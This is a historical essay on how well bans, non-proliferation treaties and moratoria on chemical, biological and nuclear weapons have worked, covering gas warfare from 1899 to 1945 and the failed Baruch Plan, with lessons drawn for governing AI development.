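# How far bans, non-proliferation treaties and moratoria on dangerous technologies have worked, and what they imply for AI

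## What a restraint regime is and how its success can be judged

A restraint regime is the set of treaties, laws, institutions and shared expectations that hold actors back from building, spreading, testing or using a technology. States agreed on one for poison gas in 1899, and later regimes covered nuclear and biological weapons, weapons in space, human cloning and heritable changes to the human genome. Some regimes have inspectors and permanent staff, while others depend on little more than the knowledge that colleagues would disapprove.

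These regimes have a mixed record. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, US President John F. Kennedy said there could be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and that, later in the 1970s, "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Today there are nine, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). But the Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in 1975 and violated it by running a programme of 40 to 50 facilities, as the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

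Neither fact shows what effect the rules had. Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments would ever want the bomb. Without a treaty, the Soviet programme might have been even larger, or more governments might have copied it.

### Five kinds of rule

Restraint regimes differ first in what they forbid.

- Bans on use: states may make and store a weapon but may not employ it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits chemical and biological weapons in war, is an example.
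- Bans on possession: states may not develop, produce or stockpile the weapon at all. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention takes this form. It contains no ban on use of its own and reaffirms the Geneva Protocol instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.
- Non-proliferation: existing holders keep the technology and nobody else may acquire it. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does this, in exchange for a promise by the nuclear powers to move towards disarmament.
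- Limits on numbers or tests: the parties accept that they will both have the weapon and cap how many they deploy, or how they test it. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range nuclear forces.
- Moratoria by scientists: researchers pause a line of work, usually voluntarily and without a fixed end date. The best-known is the pause on certain gene-splicing experiments that began in 1974. Climate scientists long observed an unwritten one on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes as a research taboo. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence.)

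The kind of rule largely determines how hard it is to check. A gas attack leaves casualties whom journalists and doctors can see, while a stockpile can sit unnoticed in a warehouse. Some agreements require verification, meaning methods for parties to check that others are complying. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with such requirements. It finds only two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that the parties have since abandoned. A government that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

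Checking is harder when a technology is dual-use and easier when it has a chokepoint. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses, so finding the equipment proves little. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* gives the standard example: any country with large pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries has the equipment and expertise that a biological weapons programme would need. A chokepoint is a scarce input with few suppliers, which outsiders can use to control the whole technology. For nuclear weapons, it is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. If inspectors can account for this material, they do not have to monitor individual physicists.

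### Five measures of success

The easiest way to measure a regime's success is to count its members. The Biological Weapons Convention had 190 parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. But joining requires little of a state, particularly one that has no laboratory capable of making biological weapons.

Compliance is whether members do what the rule requires. It is a better measure of success than membership, but it can easily mislead, because a treaty that requires nothing will have perfect compliance.

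What one would really like to know is the change in behaviour against the counterfactual, that is, against what would have happened without the regime. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz turned this idea into a score. They set actual policy against two benchmarks: the no-regime counterfactual, and a collective optimum, the best result the states could reach by acting together. The score is the share of the distance between the two that states have in fact covered:

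effectiveness = (no-regime outcome − actual outcome) ÷ (no-regime outcome − collective optimum)

A score of zero means that the regime changed nothing, and a score of one means that it achieved everything it could have. Helm and Sprinz had environmental agreements in mind, but their method can be roughly applied to Kennedy's numbers. Let the optimum be four nuclear powers (no further spread after 1963) and the actual outcome nine. If 20 states would otherwise have built the bomb, the score is 11/16, or about 0.69. If only ten would have, it is 1/6, or about 0.17. The scores differ only because of the assumed number of nuclear powers without the regime, which nobody can observe. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he gave his figures, so he had no reason to err on the low side. Even with a correct figure, the score would include the effects of everything else that held states back, such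 as alliances and expense, unless the imagined world without the treaty kept those the same.

Durability is how long a regime survives changes in politics and technology. New START expired in February 2026, and SIPRI notes that no agreement has replaced it.

The last measure is delay, meaning how many years later a capability arrives than it would have otherwise. A regime that eventually collapses can still score well, and the added years may be valuable if people use them to build defences. Geoengineering suggests how one might estimate this delay. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of technologies that someone had good reason to develop but did not, dates the first geoengineering proposals to 1974 and the breaking of the taboo to 2006. The editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.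 This suggests that disapproval had been suppressing interest, although a twentyfold rise is easier from a small base, and worry about the climate was growing anyway.

Delay can also cause further delay. AI Impacts recounts that builders of nuclear power stations at first cut their costs by a steady fraction with each doubling of total capacity. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. Engineers therefore had fewer chances to learn, and plants stayed expensive, which discouraged further construction.

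A regime can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force for more than fifty years. Yet the Soviet Union, one of the two governments that negotiated its final wording, was violating it from the year it took effect.

### Why causes are hard to establish

States choose which treaties to join, and powerful states also choose the treaties' terms. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the political scientist George Downs and his colleagues David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states generally keep their agreements. But they argued against concluding much from this, because governments tend to sign agreements that require little change from what they would have done anyway.

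Jana von Stein tested the argument on a treaty with unusually good data. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict residents' access to currency for ordinary international payments. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27 per cent less likely to impose such restrictions than non-signatories, after controlling for the obvious differences between them. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein examined when states' behaviour changed, using records of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among states that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent before signature, starting about four years ahead. During those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. The Fund had urged members to remove their restrictions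 before making the commitment. Von Stein then built a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to sound economic policy, that might lead it both to sign and to comply. In that model, the legal obligation itself had little effect on states' behaviour.

Von Stein compares the naive method to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The method makes treaties look more effective than they are, because the states that join are the ones already inclined to comply.

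Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that it screens is not evidence that it fails to constrain. They also objected that von Stein's estimator depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. The timing evidence is also open to doubt, because a government that lifts its restrictions to qualify for signature has changed its behaviour because of the treaty, but too early for a before-and-after comparison to register. Von Stein's study therefore gives good reason to distrust raw compliance rates, but weaker reason to think that treaties do nothing.

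The evidence above covers some 3,100 yearly observations of a policy that governments conduct in the open. Weapons treaties offer far fewer cases, and states hide the ones that matter most, so the known violations are only a minimum. The secrecy also lasts. Leitenberg had interviews with former officials and internal documents of the Soviet Central Committee, but still could not establish when, or whether, the Soviet biological weapons programme finally closed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review by the Federation of American Scientists of the 900-page history that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, quotes the book's warning that "much remains to be discovered".

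Technologies that nobody built leave little evidence. A cancelled weapons proposal leaves at most a file, without the factories and veterans that a working weapon leaves. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how often restraint occurs. They remember the arms races, and they tend to assume that a powerful technology could never have worked if a government turned it down.

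### Two collections of cases

Maas has tried to fill the gap by collecting examples. They include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Treaties explain only some of the cases. Some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

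The working list behind the essay holds about 160 candidates. Maas calls it preliminary, says that many entries need much more investigation, and describes the ratings of each restraint's strength as subjective. Some of the explanations are doubtful. The essay attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but weak early batteries are an obvious alternative explanation. The list also cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because there is no matching list of dangerous technologies that states did pursue. Maas suspects, perhaps rightly, that the list is too short because so many abandoned ideas left no trace, but a search for instances of restraint will also pick up projects that were simply bad ideas.

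AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test. It looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This rules out ordinary prudence, such as a state dropping a nuclear programme because it has run out of money, or an army leaving its gas shells in storage for fear of retaliation.

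AI Impacts has investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It values geoengineering, for example, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It is much less clear that this value tempted anyone in particular, since most of the benefit would have gone to the world at large. AI Impacts names this as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Its researchers brainstormed, asked around and then picked promising examples, so the cases can help show how restraint works but not how often it does. None of the three is a weapon. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans appear only on a list of plausible cases that the group has not examined.

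Both collections exist because of artificial intelligence. Some researchers think advanced AI could be dangerous enough that governments should slow or stop its development, and a common reply is that competition between companies and states makes this impossible. Past restraint is the main evidence for judging that reply. It also helps in judging when governments would need to act. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they agree that they need to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a possible pause between the United States and China and concludes that it would hold only while each side still had time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

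## 1899 to 1945: gas is banned, used and then withheld

Governments banned poison gas shells before anyone had developed one. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, they promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. This fits the argument of George Downs and his colleagues that governments readily sign agreements that require little of them.

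The declaration left several gaps. It covered only projectiles, so an army could release gas in other ways. It also covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas, which arguably exempted a shell that scattered steel fragments as well. It applied only in wars between its parties, and it lapsed once any other state joined the fighting. The United States rejected it, as Price (1995) notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*. States also remained free to make and store gas, and by 1914 the great powers had limited stocks of chemical weapons, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013).

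On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine in their own trenches and let the wind carry about 150 tons of it into British and French lines. The gas killed at least 1,000 men and injured 4,000, according to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues). A cylinder is not a projectile, so the attack fell outside the declaration's wording but defeated its purpose. Germany also disputed the idea behind the ban, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, also had an economic reason for using gas. A 2020 essay from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, quotes him on the need for a weapon that "would not excessively tax" German war industry.

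The other major powers soon used gas too. The inventor of one British delivery device calculated that mass production would cut the cost of killing Germans to sixteen shillings each. Armies also began to fire gas in shells, which the Hague delegates had meant to prevent. The popular history site HistoryNet reports that, by some estimates, a third of all artillery munitions contained gas by the end of the war. By then the declaration no longer bound anyone, because the United States had entered the war in 1917 without having accepted it.

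Casualty figures are rough. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, gives an estimate of half a million victims, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute says fewer than 5 per cent of the men exposed to gas died. Multiplying the two gives fewer than 25,000 deaths, but the true number could be higher, since more men may have been exposed than were counted as victims. At Ypres, where the troops had no protection, about one casualty in five died. Respirators later reduced the effects of gas, and gas did not decide the war.

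### The Geneva Protocol

Price and Tannenwald describe how the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby in the United States and Britain added to the public dread of gas after the First World War by exaggerating its danger. The industry wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the lobby wanted to save the armies' chemical warfare departments. Their campaign backfired because it strengthened the demand for a ban.

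At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts concluded that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases, or restrict the manufacture of chemicals with large peacetime uses. It recommended only a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overrode this advice and secured a treaty that banned all use of gas in war. The treaty never took effect because France disliked its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

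The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, considered asking scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas, so that no government could gain from secrecy. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, suggested the idea, but the League's advisers replied that they knew of no way to persuade scientists to publish, as the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

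In May 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. This was effectively a non-proliferation rule, and countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be unable to match a neighbour that had one. Delegates also had no good way to distinguish a war gas from an industrial chemical. They instead agreed on a ban on use that any state could join, and extended it to bacteriological warfare at Poland's insistence.

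The resulting Geneva Protocol took effect in February 1928. It forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which closed the gap that Germany had exploited at Ypres by releasing gas from cylinders. But it has no inspectors, and it leaves states free to develop, produce and stockpile gas. The parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", so the promise did not protect colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined. Many governments also reserved the right to ignore the Protocol toward any state whose forces violated it, or whose allies' forces did. Price points out that these reservations turned the Protocol into a pledge not to use gas first.

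Neither the United States nor Japan ratified the Geneva Protocol before the Second World War, according to the notes on the text in *Primary Documents*. Senator David Reed, an American opponent, argued that the ban was less humane than gas because it would force American soldiers to shoot, stab or blow up enemies whom they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the Protocol but used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. It justified this by saying that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation", rather than by arguing, as Germany had twenty years earlier, that gas was no crueller than other weapons. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the norm against gas was real but limited, since Europeans applied it much less to colonial wars than to wars among industrial powers. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence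 journal, finds a similar hierarchy of victims over the past century, with more gas attacks on civilians in non-Western countries and few international repercussions.

Japan used gas in China. It had not ratified the Protocol, so it violated the norm behind the treaty but not a legal obligation under it. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) shows that by 1942 the reports reaching Britain left little doubt about the gas attacks. The British Army thought it best to ignore the reports, since retaliation might provoke Japanese gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. After the war, prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal did not pursue Japan's use of gas.

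Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas on a comparable scale, so the Protocol's only real sanction was missing in both wars.

### Why armies in Europe withheld gas

When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, while both prepared to use it. US President Franklin Roosevelt later made the same promise (quoted in War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used In WWII?*). Most military experts had expected the great powers to use gas again. But apart from isolated incidents, they did not use it on Europe's battlefields during the war, even when Germany was close to collapse.

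This restraint applied only on the battlefield. Nazi Germany murdered people, most of them Jews, with gas in its camps on an enormous scale. Its leaders plainly had no moral objection to gas, so something else must explain why their armies withheld it in battle.

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation, and there is good evidence for it. In 1942 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that such threats significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. The explanation also accounts for why Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it.

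But EuropeNow's review of *Holding Their Breath*, Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied gas policy, points out that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities. Fear might also have encouraged either side to strike first. General Herman Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, thought that if two armies were equally prepared, the attacker had the advantage because it could complete its preparations and choose the time and place.

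The Pacific war is another difficulty. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that the United States faced no threat of retaliation there. The second claim is probably too strong, given Britain's fears for India in 1942, but it is more convincing for the last year of the war. Instead of using gas, American forces attacked the caves with flamethrowers, which suggests that the objection to gas had little to do with how much it made people suffer.

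Price's explanation is that a norm had set gas apart from other weapons. Governments had described gas as uncivilised for decades, which made using it a momentous political decision, unlike using a new explosive. On this view, the norm also made threats of retaliation work better for gas than for bombs, because both sides already regarded gas as a weapon they might never use. But Price notes that American restraint was weakening by 1945, after years of racist propaganda against the Japanese and the death of Roosevelt, who had firmly opposed gas. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against Japan that year, but the war ended before it became clear whether the norm would hold.

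Statistical work has not settled whether norms or deterrence explain the decline in gas use. One analysis of twentieth-century wars between states credited norms, but *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* (Allison and Herzog, 2019) replies that inaccurate data and neglected alternatives may undermine that result.

Legro offers a better test by comparing gas with two other methods that governments had condemned between the wars: bombing civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships without regard for their crews. Britain and Germany wanted to limit all three in 1939, but the limits on bombing and submarine attacks soon failed. A German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* on the day Britain declared war, killing 112 people, and within weeks Germany had largely abandoned its restrictions. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London by accident, and Britain responded by bombing Berlin.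 A general norm against barbaric warfare cannot explain why only the limits on gas held.

Gas had its share of dangerous incidents too:

- In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and killed several Germans. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. When the German foreign ministry wanted to use the attack for propaganda, General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it.
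- In summer 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and otherwise ignored the matter.
- In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The Allies at first censored the news. When they could no longer keep it secret, they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first.
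- During the fighting at Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell struck an Allied store of chemical munitions, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told the German commander that it was an accident, and the German believed it.

Legro argues that gas was withheld because soldiers on both sides disliked it. British officers looked down on technical specialists and resented the civilian chemists who came with gas. The Royal Air Force was readier to consider gas but did not want it to take money or space from explosive and incendiary bombs. German generals planned for fast advances, which gas would have slowed by filling supply lines with special equipment and producing casualties who needed intensive care. In contrast, the German submarine service had trained its crews to attack merchant shipping, and the Royal Air Force believed that bombing could win wars.

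By Legro's own scoring, military culture correctly predicts whether an incident would occur or escalate in all seven cases of submarine, air and gas warfare. The traditional view that armed forces always push for escalation is right in three. The result is impressive, although Legro judged both what each theory predicted and what each service believed. The comparison also concerns accidents and misunderstandings, so it explains less about why nobody deliberately started a gas war. Legro notes other reasons for Germany to hold back: many of its newest chemical agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, raw materials ran short, and early victories with conventional weapons made gas seem unnecessary.

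The law may partly explain why armies were unprepared to use gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, and Price cites evidence that legal restraints were partly responsible for its low priority in Germany. This effect is hard to separate from the soldiers' own preferences, because an army that dislikes a weapon can cite a law against it as a reason to neglect it. Most plausibly, dislike and poor preparation kept commanders from pressing for gas, and fear of retaliation gave them a strong argument against it whenever someone else suggested it. The Protocol probably contributed to both, but the comparison with submarines and bombing makes it unlikely that the rule alone would have been enough.

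### Enforcing a ban by retaliation

Retaliation protects only those who can retaliate or who have an ally willing to do it for them. It also requires someone to decide whether a violation has occurred, and the Protocol created no body to do this. Churchill's promise to Stalin alarmed the British chiefs of staff because they could not check a Soviet report of a German gas attack, and a false or mistaken one could have drawn Britain into chemical warfare. Governments dealt with the problem by ignoring violations. In late 1940, when Britain heard that Italy might be preparing to use gas in Ethiopia again, the War Office told its commander in the Middle East not to publicise any attack. This lowered the risk of a gas war with Germany but left any victims unprotected.

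A threat to retaliate also gives every government a reason to keep the weapon. The ship at Bari was carrying mustard gas so that the Allies could retaliate if Germany used gas. Soldiers and about 1,000 civilians died there, many from contaminated air and water. States agreed to a worldwide ban on possessing chemical weapons only in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, after Iraq had used gas against Iran.

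## 1939 to 1949: attempts to control the atomic bomb before an arms race

In the 1920s the League of Nations had looked for a way to make scientists publish what they knew about poison gas. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to get his colleagues to keep their uranium research secret. He could not suppress the most important discovery, and in 1946 governments discussed controlling the bomb's materials rather than the knowledge of how to make it.

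Fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus by a neutron. Each split releases energy and more neutrons. If the neutrons from each split cause more than one further split on average, the chain reaction grows exponentially and can end in an explosion. Natural uranium cannot explode in this way, because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. The rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers need slow and expensive physical processes to separate the two. They can also run natural uranium in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. Both routes to fissile material require a large industry. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent about 80 per cent of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the fissile material, and 4 per cent on Los Alamos,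 where scientists designed the bombs (Toby Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and transferred his patent on it to the British Navy to keep it secret. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium, and he published the result almost immediately despite his worries about the Nazi regime. Szilard realised that fission might make a chain reaction possible. He planned to ask two leading physicists, Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. In the previous six years only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction, but after the news of fission came out, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week.

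Fermi resisted secrecy but eventually agreed to withhold his results. Joliot-Curie's team refused, and published two papers in *Nature* in March and April 1939. The second showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie both had a personal interest in publishing their discoveries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle, because he thought science should be open and stand above national disputes.

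Szilard had more success with later discoveries. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his work on graphite, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor so that they cause more fission. German physicists had mismeasured graphite's properties and rejected it, so their reactor work depended on heavy water, a scarce alternative whose main source the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's results might have alerted them to their mistake. However, Soviet physicists published accurate findings on graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. Szilard also stopped an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb, but German scientists worked out the idea for themselves in July 1940.

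Soviet scientists noticed that prominent names had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned a case study from the researcher Katja Grace to check whether Szilard had foreseen the danger and reduced it (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Grace judged his success "at best limited or ambiguous", according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The campaign probably contributed to later government censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research.

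Szilard's secrecy campaign was closer to non-proliferation than to a moratorium, because he wanted to keep the knowledge from Germany while the United States used it. He persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939 about the danger of a German bomb, and Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project.

### What leaked from the Manhattan Project

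The US government later took over keeping atomic research secret, but Soviet spies obtained much of it anyway. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research, at about the same time as American scientists learned of that work. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned through espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, a route to the bomb that they had missed. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, an American machinist there, passed on details of implosion, the very difficult technique of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives.

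Ord finds that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He reports a common estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one or two years. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed the first Soviet test only until 1950 or 1951. The bombing of Hiroshima also revealed one of the most important secrets, that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

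The US government then published some of the rest. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved an official account of it, the Smyth Report, partly to set limits on what scientists could discuss. It appeared three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Soviet readers compared its first two editions, noticed that Groves had cut a sentence about a problem at the Hanford reactors, and inferred that the problem was important.

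German and Japanese spies seem to have accomplished little, so the secrecy may have worked better against those countries. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including an existing spy network and many foreigners sympathetic to communism, but he still expects espionage to remain very hard to defend against. The Soviet case shows at least that wartime security could not protect a large project from a determined ally.

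### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Bohr thought that secrecy would lead to an arms race. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on international control. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so telling Stalin would have revealed less than Churchill supposed.

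In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American proposal, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, was the main author of its report, which came out in March 1946.

The report's authors thought that inspection alone would not be enough. If countries could run their own plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to detect the diversion of small amounts of material or guess at a government's intentions. The authors therefore proposed to take the dangerous plants out of national hands:

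1. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own all uranium and thorium mines and every plant that refined the ore or produced fissile material.
2. Governments would shut down their own "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military applications. Any national plant for making fissile material would therefore be a violation in itself, whatever the government said it was for.
3. The Authority would have its own reactors and laboratories, and would research weapons as well as power. Otherwise its staff might not know enough to recognise a new threat.
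4. It would spread its facilities among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed.
5. It would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope meant to make it unusable in bombs. It would also license and inspect these stations.
6. The United States would transfer its bombs, materials and plants to the Authority in stages, but could continue its atomic work until the Authority existed.

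The report left open whether the Authority would destroy the American bombs or keep them to enforce the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because supporters of international control disagreed about it.

Denaturing was a worse problem because it does not work reliably. The report admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with enough effort and skill, and Groves and several scientists soon criticised the idea. Without denaturing, fuel for an ordinary power station could become material for a bomb, and the plan's distinction between safe and dangerous activities would have been much harder to maintain.

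The authors also thought that uranium ore was rare enough to control. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that by the 1950s ore had proved more abundant, which made owning all the mines unworkable. This mistake was probably less damaging, because a country with its own ore would still have needed large plants to turn it into fissile material.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

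President Harry Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Joshua Williams (2005) recounts.

Baruch kept the Authority but gave mining and refining back to private industry. He demanded that violations bring "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include an atomic attack, and wanted to end the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable.

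The public argument was mostly about the veto. Baruch did not want a permanent member of the Security Council to be able to block its own punishment for breaking the treaty. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the point unimportant because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by going to war, whatever the Council did. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had made so much of the issue that he left himself little room to compromise.

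The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. It would have banned the making and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would have punished violations under its own laws, and the veto would have remained.

The two governments therefore disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. A fair sequence was hard to design because either order put one side at risk. If inspection came first, the United States could learn about Soviet mines and laboratories and then abandon the process with its arsenal intact. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium resources, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start.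 If disarmament came first, the United States would give up its bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists were secretly building their own.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers treated as a veto. Negotiations continued until 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

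### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. He also opposed foreign inspections on Soviet territory, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would probably have seemed to him a threat to Soviet security.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a report for RAND, an American policy research institute, emphasise that the terms were unfair. As Hatz summarises it, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Baruch's order of stages supports this reading, as does Summerscales's observation that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. But expressing interest did not commit them to anything, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that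 by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, the two explanations are hard to separate, because the American monopoly was part of Stalin's reason for wanting a bomb. Fairer terms would have weakened that reason, but Stalin would still have had to accept inspectors.

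Secrecy made the American government less willing to compromise. Groves insisted that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to build a bomb soon. The government's leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But secrecy rules prevented them and Szilard from challenging Groves effectively, and officials who expected a long monopoly saw little urgency in giving it up. The rules also kept the government from knowing how few bombs it had. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196 bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

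Domestic politics also affected the plan. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Reports in February 1946 of Soviet spies made sharing even less popular. Truman chose Baruch largely because he was acceptable to Congress and conservatives. The scientists who might have corrected the plan's technical mistakes spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy within the United States.

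These problems help explain why the American offer was poor, but Zaidi and Dafoe think a better offer would probably have failed too. In their view, success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

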